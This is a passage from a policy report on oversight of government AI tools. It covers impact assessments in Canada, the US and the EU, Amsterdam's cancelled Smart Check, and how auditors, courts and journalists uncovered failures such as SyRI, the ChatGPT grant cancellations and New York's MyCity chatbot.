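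The last exemption is a waiver, which a chief AI officer can grant if following a practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. It is the most open-ended of the four exemptions, yet agencies seem to use it least. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) examined 20 agencies' compliance plans and found that most described a waiver process but none reported granting one.

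The difference in paperwork may explain this. A chief AI officer can't delegate the decision to grant a waiver, must recertify the waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. A determination that a tool is not high-impact needs only a written note from an appropriate official, which OMB sees if it asks. Agencies must publish summaries of both, but an official who wants to avoid the minimum practices can more easily argue that the tool was never high-impact than get a waiver.

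### What happened around the deadline

Several of the most intrusive tools had been running for months without the required safeguards. ICE officers began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that compares faces and fingerprints with government records, in May 2025. DHS classed it as high-impact, but by January 2026 ICE had not finished the impact assessment, set up monitoring for harm or created a way to appeal. Existing tools had until April to comply, so this wasn't necessarily a breach. But officers had already relied on the app for eight months, and stopping it would have disrupted their work.

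The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) was in a similar position. Biometric Update's *FBI's AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn't keeping up* counted nine high-impact uses in the FBI's part of the 2025 inventory, all deployed. It cited an outside analysis that found none had completed the required steps as the deadline approached. Vendors built the platforms for eight of the nine, and the FBI told auditors in 2024 that vendors' secrecy was a barrier to adopting AI. OMB's rule still requires agencies without access to a model to test it by other means.

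The evidence from after April is thinner. The safeguards that DHS added to its inventory in July suggest that the deadline made officials do some of the work, or at least record it. But a completed inventory field doesn't show when the work was done or whether anybody switched off the tool while the work was unfinished. It is unclear whether any agency has shut down a tool because it failed to meet the minimum practices.

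### The European Union's postponed assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment for most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act, such as those that evaluate eligibility for benefits. The requirement also covers banks that use AI to score people's creditworthiness and insurers that use it to price life and health cover. Systems that manage critical infrastructure are exempt.

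Before first using the system, the organisation must describe how and how often it will use it, who could be affected, and what harm they might suffer. It must also explain how people will oversee the system and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. This is an advantage over the Canadian and American rules, which do not require organisations to send assessments to an outside body with enforcement powers.

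The EU has postponed these duties, among others, because the technical standards and guidance that companies needed were late. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including benefits, policing and migration, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Public bodies can carry out an assessment voluntarily before then, and data protection law already requires a similar one for risky uses of personal data. But *High Risk Categorisations in GDPR vs AI Act*, a comparison of guidance from 30 European countries, found gaps and differences in when national regulators require that assessment for AI.

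The Act also has its own version of "principal basis". A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people. The supplier makes this judgement first, and could argue that a summary of Berg's file is only preparation, although the summary determined what the caseworker knew about her. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), issued in May, include a section on how human involvement affects classification, and much will depend on the final wording.

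Campaigners want a stronger process before the duties begin. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, calls for ways to challenge an assessment's results and to hold organisations to account if they ignore its recommendations. It also asks for money to involve the public and for regulators who can step in before harm occurs. Most public bodies would find the funding hardest, because paying claimants to take part in a consultation would leave less money for the service itself.

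### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built a predictive system called Smart Check to identify welfare applications that deserved closer investigation, and wanted to do so without repeating the discrimination of the childcare benefits scandal. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reconstructed the project in a joint investigation published in 2025.

The developers chose a type of model that let them inspect how it produced its results. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and whether they had claimed benefits before, but leaving out gender, nationality and age. The city also sought advice from outside experts and from its Participation Council, which represents benefit claimants. The city continued with the project despite the council's objections.

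Leaving out nationality did not prevent bias. In the team's tests on past cases, the first model wrongly flagged people from migrant backgrounds more often than others, probably because other facts about them correlated with nationality or because earlier investigators had been more suspicious of them. The team gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and the gap shrank.

In spring 2023 the city tried the corrected model for three months on nearly 1,600 real applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at picking out applications worth investigating. The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, cancelled the project that November, after the city had spent roughly €500,000 on it.

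The live trial was decisive. The consultation raised objections of principle that the city was willing to override, and the bias test on old cases led to a repair that seemed successful. Only the trial showed that the repair had not carried over to new applicants and that the tool had no advantage to offset its errors. The result also went to someone with the authority to cancel the project, who had a political reason to take it seriously after the childcare benefits scandal.

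Letting a city or agency try a tool on a small scale is sensible, since a trial can reveal problems that a questionnaire would miss. Amsterdam measured the errors for each group and compared the tool with its caseworkers, but under the American exemption for pilots, an agency has to do these things only if it decides they are practicable.

The method used to test Smart Check would need changing for a generative tool. A predictive system either flags an application or doesn't, so analysts can count the wrong flags in each group. To test a summariser, the city would have to run it on real files, have people who had read each file mark what the summary left out, and compare the decisions of caseworkers who had the summary with those of caseworkers who didn't. That would cost much more per case. But Amsterdam's trial lasted only three months, and many councils already pilot transcription tools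 for longer.

### Assessments against the four tests

The four tests for telling a working check from a nominal one give these results.

| Assessment | Covers the systems in use? | Is the record true? | Does anyone use it? | Has it changed or stopped a deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | AI summaries are in scope, but departments had published only 18 assessments by 2024 | Experts should check it, except at Level I | Little evidence | Unknown, since early versions usually stay private |
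| United States | Agencies can rule a tool out | Many safeguards were unfinished in early 2026 | Journalists and think tanks use the published parts | Some tools gained safeguards, others left the high-impact category |
| European Union | Most high-risk public uses, from December 2027 | Too early to know | Regulators will receive the results | Not yet in force |
| Smart Check | One named system | The trial tested it on real applications | The alderman did | Yes, the city cancelled the tool |

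Like the registers, none of these covers an employee's use of a personal ChatGPT account. Canada's wide scope is its best feature. A Canadian department that gave caseworkers an AI summariser would have to complete an assessment, whereas an American agency could argue that the summary was not a principal basis for the decision. The Home Office completed assessments of its asylum tools, but it has released its data protection assessments only in redacted form, so they would do poorly on the third test.

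### Agencies marking their own work

Critics object that the organisation that wants the tool also judges its risks. A Canadian department answers the questionnaire itself and picks the experts who review it, and an American agency uses a reviewer from its own staff. The researcher Fenwick McKelvey told Research Money that the questionnaire format may limit Canada's assessment tool as a means of evaluation, and that its impact score leaves room for interpretation. In the invented example, one generous answer about safeguards would lower the level.

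Canada has tried to limit the conflict of interest. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) recommends reviewers from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. Reviewers must disclose their connections to the project, and payment for the review may count as a conflict. If they find a wrong answer in the assessment, they should stop reviewing until the department has dealt with it. These are good rules, but the department still chooses and vets the reviewers, and it can publish a summary instead of the full review.

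Defenders of self-assessment argue that the department knows how staff will use the tool, while an outsider would have to rely on what the department disclosed. Officials may also take a risk more seriously if they have identified it themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* draws on the institute's work with the NHS AI Lab, a British health service AI programme, and concludes that impact assessments help make accountability part of practice. Amsterdam's experience partly supports the case for self-assessment, since the city evaluated its own tool and cancelled it. But the city had designed a trial that could produce an unwelcome result, and a questionnaire completed at a desk rarely produces one.

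Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) breaks an assessment process into ten components, each of which can fail in its own way, so strength in one, such as a good questionnaire, can't make up for the lack of another, such as a means of redress. Some weaknesses are easy to fix. Canada could publish the design-stage assessment alongside the final one and have outside experts recheck a random sample of Level I projects. It could also give "don't know" the highest score instead of the lowest, so that departments had a reason to get answers from the vendor before buying.

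## Auditors, inspectors, courts and journalists

Amsterdam cancelled Smart Check because the city's own trial exposed the tool's errors. Few public bodies have discovered their failures this way. Outsiders uncovered most of the known failures in welfare, policing and immigration, sometimes years after the harm began.

### Who found each failure

The table covers fifteen cases in which somebody identified a definite error, a breach of the rules or an unlawful practice. It leaves out experiments, warnings about what a tool might do, and allegations still under investigation, such as those in Derbyshire. "None known" means nobody has publicly pointed to a register entry or assessment for that use.

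| Case | Who found it | How | Register entry or assessment | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Recipients and outside critics | Checking debts against payslips and the law | No register yet | Refunds and compensation |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Families, their lawyers, the ombudsman | Complaints and legal cases | No register until 2022 | Government resigned, compensation |
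| SyRI, Netherlands | Campaign groups | Lawsuit | No register yet | Court stopped it |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | The city | Live trial | Bias tests and consultation | Cancelled |
| Suicidal thoughts in a care note, Britain | The social worker | Reading the draft | None known | Claim deleted |
| Copilot remarks in family court reports, Cornwall | Readers of the reports | Remarks left in the text | None known | Judge raised disclosure of AI |
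| Invented sources in Deloitte's welfare review | A university researcher | Knowing the field | None known | Partial refund, corrected report |
| Nevada's appeals tool | The agency | Accuracy tests | None known | Launch delayed |
| Officer turned into a frog, Utah | Someone in the department | Reading the draft | None known | Draft corrected |
| ChatGPT in a use-of-force report, Chicago | A federal judge | Body-camera video | None known | Agents lost credibility |
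| Invented football match, Birmingham | Journalists, inspectors and a member of the force | News reports and interviews | None known | Chief constable retired, conduct investigations |
| Faulty asylum summaries, Britain | Home Office specialists | Spot checks, published after information requests | Redacted assessments, no entry | Tool still in use |
| Copilot and ChatGPT in asylum casework | The borders inspector | Inspection | None known | Managers said they had dealt with it |
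| MyCity chatbot, New York | Journalists | Asking it questions | None known | Warnings added, later closure plan |
| Humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT, US | Organisations that sued | Documents and sworn testimony | None known | Court blocked the cancellations |

Agencies' own staff found the problem in five of the fifteen cases: Smart Check, the care note, Nevada's tool, the frog and the asylum summaries. Outsiders found it in nine, and in the football match case it took both staff and outsiders. Nobody is known to have found any of the problems through a register entry.

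The table is a biased sample because it includes only failures that someone noticed, which tend to be errors that look absurd or that a reader can look up. Suppose that an agency's AI tools produce 1,000 fabrications and 1,000 serious omissions a year, and that outsiders notice one fabrication in ten but only one omission in a hundred. The public would hear of 100 fabrications and ten omissions, and might conclude that omissions were rare.

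The sample also understates how often staff catch mistakes. A social worker who deletes an invented sentence has little reason to tell anyone. The split between five and nine therefore reflects who made failures public and is weak evidence of who is better at finding them.

### An inspector general and a missing pilot

Auditors can look for failures that nobody has complained about. In the United States, most large agencies have an inspector general, an independent office that investigates the agency from within and reports to Congress. In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA), which supports loans to small firms, published a review of the agency's AI governance. The SBA had not finished an AI strategy or a policy on generative AI, had not convened its AI governance board, and had no process for identifying high-impact uses, according to *SBA gets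 another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026).

The inspector general also found a use of AI that readers of the SBA's public inventory would not have known about. In January 2026 the agency had signed a $300,000 deal with Palantir to pilot fraud detection in pandemic loans. The inspector general thought the pilot met the definition of high-impact AI. SBA managers disagreed, although the model could flag loans as fraudulent. By July the agency had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers linked to $10 billion in suspected pandemic fraud, as Smith (2026) reports in *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud*. It is unclear how many the Palantir software had flagged.

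By contrast, someone relying on the SBA's AI inventory would have thought that the agency barely used AI. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that the SBA published no inventory from 2021 to 2024. Its first, in March 2026, listed seven uses, which officials said were "not close to full implementation".

The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including a process for collecting information on every use of AI. The inspector general will close each recommendation only when managers supply evidence that they have acted on it, but cannot order an agency to switch off a tool.

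Other auditors have found similar gaps. According to a September 2026 report, the Internal Revenue Service had not yet assessed the risks of some of its hundreds of AI uses (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*).

### When agencies refuse to answer

Auditors depend on access to records. GAO spent 18 months examining what the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation that President Trump created in January 2025, could see in six agencies' computer systems. That audit concerned data security rather than AI, but an audit of an AI assistant would need much the same evidence, such as who had access to which files and what they did with them.

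In *DOGE* (2026), GAO reports that four of the six agencies gave it some information on access. They acknowledged that DOGE teams could use more than 23 systems, some containing personal data, but GAO could not establish whether team members could view or change that data. The other two, the SBA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, did not answer. Only three agencies supplied anything on security controls, and the information was incomplete. The Department of Education produced signed computer rules for five of its six team members and did not respond to repeated requests for the sixth.

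Agencies gave several reasons for withholding information from GAO, according to *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026). Three cited lawsuits or the nature of the information. A lawyer for the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration argued that GAO had no authority to audit at the request of a committee's senior minority member. GAO replied that it had a legal right to the information and that the same agencies had provided such material for earlier audits.

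GAO did better where it got access, and its audits could clear an agency as well as find fault with it. In April 2026 it reported that the Treasury bureau that handles federal payments had not fully applied its security controls to DOGE staff, and that one team member had failed to secure information properly. By September the bureau had implemented none of GAO's six recommendations. Another April audit found no evidence that DOGE staff had entered the National Labor Relations Board's systems.

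Auditors also need staff. A report by Democrats on the House Oversight Committee found that the Treasury's internal watchdog had lost nearly a third of its workforce and that those at other departments had also shrunk, according to Bloomberg Tax's *DOGE 'Starved' Internal Watchdogs of Personnel, Democrats Say* (2026). The report comes from one party, but the staff losses should be easy to verify.

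Some inspectors are using generative AI themselves. Graham (2026), in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*, reports that the Veterans Affairs inspector general uses Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts and other inspection evidence. This could help a small office read more, but it also exposes inspectors to the same AI omissions they may need to investigate.

### Three of ten posts at the Pentagon

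Because the US Defense Department is exempt from the AI inventories, outsiders depend heavily on auditors to learn how it uses AI. In October 2026 GAO reported that the department had counted 378 AI uses. GAO also examined the division responsible for testing and monitoring whether the department's AI is safe and trustworthy.

Only three of that division's ten authorised posts were filled in February 2026, Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. The department had approved the posts in 2023, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. A council that should have coordinated the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Four parts of the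 department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that would have been easier to solve together.

Of the 64 pieces of work in the department's plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April 2026. GAO did not link the vacancies to any particular AI failure, and nine of the ten military components it surveyed had at least begun to set up their own oversight bodies. The survey covered one AI use in each component and does not represent the whole department. The staffing figure is still useful because a policy document would have shown a complete oversight structure.

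The department agreed to give the council a charter and address the vacancies. GAO has asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out some of GAO's earlier AI recommendations, which remained open.

### Inspectors who can question staff

Inspectors can interview people as well as read documents, so they can find AI use that the documents don't reveal. Cooke interviewed 20 people and collected about 200 documents about the decision to exclude Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters. The chief constable told both the inspectors and MPs that the force had not used AI for its report, and only another interviewee's account revealed the Copilot search.

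Journalists doubted the report before inspectors did. In November 2025 *The Sunday Times* obtained a police document and asked the Dutch police about it, and they did not recognise some of its claims. It is unclear who first noticed that the West Ham match had never happened. It took an inspector with access to staff to explain how one false claim got into the evidence.

### The SyRI judgment

SyRI (from the Dutch for "system risk indication") let Dutch agencies combine data such as work, benefits, tax and housing records, then use a risk model to select people for fraud investigations. The agencies applied it in particular neighbourhoods. Civil liberties groups and a trade union federation sued the state, and the district court in The Hague ruled in their favour on 5 February 2020.

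The court accepted that the state had good reason to fight welfare fraud and could use new technology to do it. But Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private life, so the benefits had to justify the intrusion. The court held that a government introducing new technology has a special responsibility to balance the two properly.

The state would not disclose SyRI's risk model or indicators, because people might learn to evade the system. The court therefore could not check how SyRI reached its results or settle the parties' dispute about how sophisticated the software was. People SyRI flagged had no automatic right to be told, which made it hard for them to defend themselves. The court also saw a risk that using the system in poor neighbourhoods would reinforce prejudice. It concluded that the law behind SyRI lacked enough transparency and safeguards to justify the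 intrusion, and so breached Article 8. The government did not appeal.

The state lost because outsiders could not verify the system, even though the court did not find that SyRI had wrongly accused any particular person. Campaigners against the Home Office's asylum tools could make a similar argument about its refusal to publish the summariser's prompt, since Article 8 also binds Britain. A British court would not have to follow the Dutch one, though, and might see an official's summary as less intrusive than a search across many databases.

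### Suing without being told

Campaign groups could bring the SyRI case because Dutch law lets organisations sue to protect a general interest, so they did not need to find someone the software had flagged.

An individual usually has a harder task. Leila, the invented asylum claimant whose summary left out a militia's visit in June, would receive a refusal letter signed by an official. To challenge the use of AI, she would have to suspect that a tool had summarised her interview, obtain the summary, find the omission and show that it affected the decision. In England she would normally have three months at most to apply for judicial review. In American federal courts, she would have to show a concrete injury and trace it to the conduct she was challenging. Tracing it would be very hard without the summary.

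She can still appeal against the refusal on its merits, but a successful appeal might never reveal the tool's part in the refusal, as in Anna Berg's invented case. Stating in every decision letter that AI had summarised the interview, and attaching the summary, would remove much of the difficulty with little extra work.

### ChatGPT and the cancelled grants

People who know they have lost something can sometimes find out later that AI was involved. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US agency that funds scholars and writers, cancelled grants worth more than $100 million. Academic organisations and writers sued over the cancellations, so they did not need to know first that AI had played a part.

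The lawsuit forced the government to hand over documents and two members of DOGE to testify under oath. According to ACLS (2026), one of the organisations that sued, the documents showed that DOGE had used a flawed ChatGPT process to identify diversity programmes. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that the lead DOGE staff admitted using ChatGPT to search for grants related in any way to diversity, equity and inclusion. According to SDNY Blog, they gave the chatbot only cursory grant descriptions and relied heavily on the rationales it produced.

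Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the grantees in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026). She found "not a scintilla of evidence" that DOGE staff had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's rationales made sense, as the Miami Herald reports. She also rejected any attempt to separate the government from the tool:

> "The government cannot escape liability for DOGE's work by scapegoating ChatGPT."

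McMahon held that the cancellations discriminated by viewpoint, violated equal protection, and came from officials with no legal authority to make them. The government would probably have lost even if a person had sorted the grants by hand using the same criteria, so ChatGPT was not the main reason for the outcome. The ruling's importance for AI is narrower. It suggests that an agency cannot defend an unconstitutional choice by blaming the software, and that a court may check whether anybody reviewed the output even if an official signed the decision, as the NEH's chairperson did here.

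In the Canadian visa case, *Haghshenas*, by contrast, the court accepted that an officer had made the decision. Both outcomes depended partly on evidence of what the officials had done. The American plaintiffs got that evidence through lawyers and sworn testimony, which an unemployed worker disputing one week's benefit would rarely have.

### Journalists and the MyCity chatbot

Journalists can test a public chatbot without a court order. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023. In March 2024 The Markup, a non-profit newsroom that investigates technology, asked it questions and compared the answers with city law. Besides its bad advice about workers' tips, the chatbot wrongly indicated that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash.

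Reporters chose topics where a mistake would matter, so their tests did not estimate an overall error rate. But the system can repeat a wrong answer about a landlord's legal duties to everyone who asks, so even a few examples justified action.

The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings that answers could be wrong. Eric Adams, then the mayor, defended trying the technology in public and fixing problems as they appeared. In January 2026 his successor, Zohran Mamdani, said he planned to scrap it, citing its cost and poor performance. The Markup's reporting had alerted business owners to the errors early on, but it took about 22 months to lead to this decision.

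Reporters could not test a caseworker's summariser in the same way, because they have no login and the files are confidential. They would need a leak, a willing claimant or an information request. The Open Rights Group's six months of requests about asylum summaries worked only because Home Office specialists had already recorded their checks. Such requests cannot obtain error figures that an agency does not keep.

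### What survives for a later inquiry

Auditors, courts and journalists can examine only evidence somebody has kept. On 21 August 2026 the US National Archives, which regulates federal record-keeping, told agencies that using AI does not in itself create a federal record, and gave its reasoning in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*.

Under the Federal Records Act, information is a record only if an agency made or received it in the course of public business. It must also be preserved, or be appropriate for preservation, as evidence of what the government did or because the information itself is valuable. The National Archives treats unused AI queries much like an official's rough notes, which the agency need not keep if they served only the official's convenience. An agency also does not necessarily "receive" text that stays on ChatGPT's or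 Claude's servers and never enters the agency's own systems.

The same text can become a record depending on how officials use it. Agencies should consider, among other things, whether officials relied on it in a decision, shared it with colleagues or put it into an official system. The guidance would probably affect a benefits decision in these ways.

| Material | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Search made out of curiosity and never used | Not a record |
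| AI summary saved in the claimant's file and used to decide | Record |
| Early AI draft of the letter that nobody else saw | Often not a record |
| Automatic log of an official's prompts | Not a record merely because the system kept it |

This is a reasonable way to avoid storing every trivial question. *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says* (Will, 2026) reports that agencies are mainly responsible for deciding what qualifies, and that the archives will advise on individual cases. The guidance also restates that agencies' records policies must protect the rights of people their actions affect and allow proper scrutiny by Congress.

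But somebody has to recognise the material's importance before it disappears. A caseworker may sincerely believe that she relied on the file and only glanced at the summary, even though the summary shaped what she looked for. Some AI products also let users switch their activity logs on or off. The archives says that a log becomes a record if, for example, an agency captures it for an investigation. The agency can do that only if the log still exists when the investigation begins.

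An agency may destroy some "intermediary" records once it has created the document that follows them, and "transitory" records once it no longer needs them. Even if an AI draft counted as a record, an agency could therefore lawfully destroy it soon after sending the letter if it fell into either category. Separate duties to preserve evidence for a lawsuit, which the guidance does not cover, might prevent this, but a claimant who has not been told about the AI is unlikely to threaten a lawsuit soon enough to trigger them.

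California's rule that police must keep the first AI draft avoids this problem. A benefits agency could similarly save, automatically, every AI summary that an official opens before deciding a claim, whether or not she thinks she relied on it.
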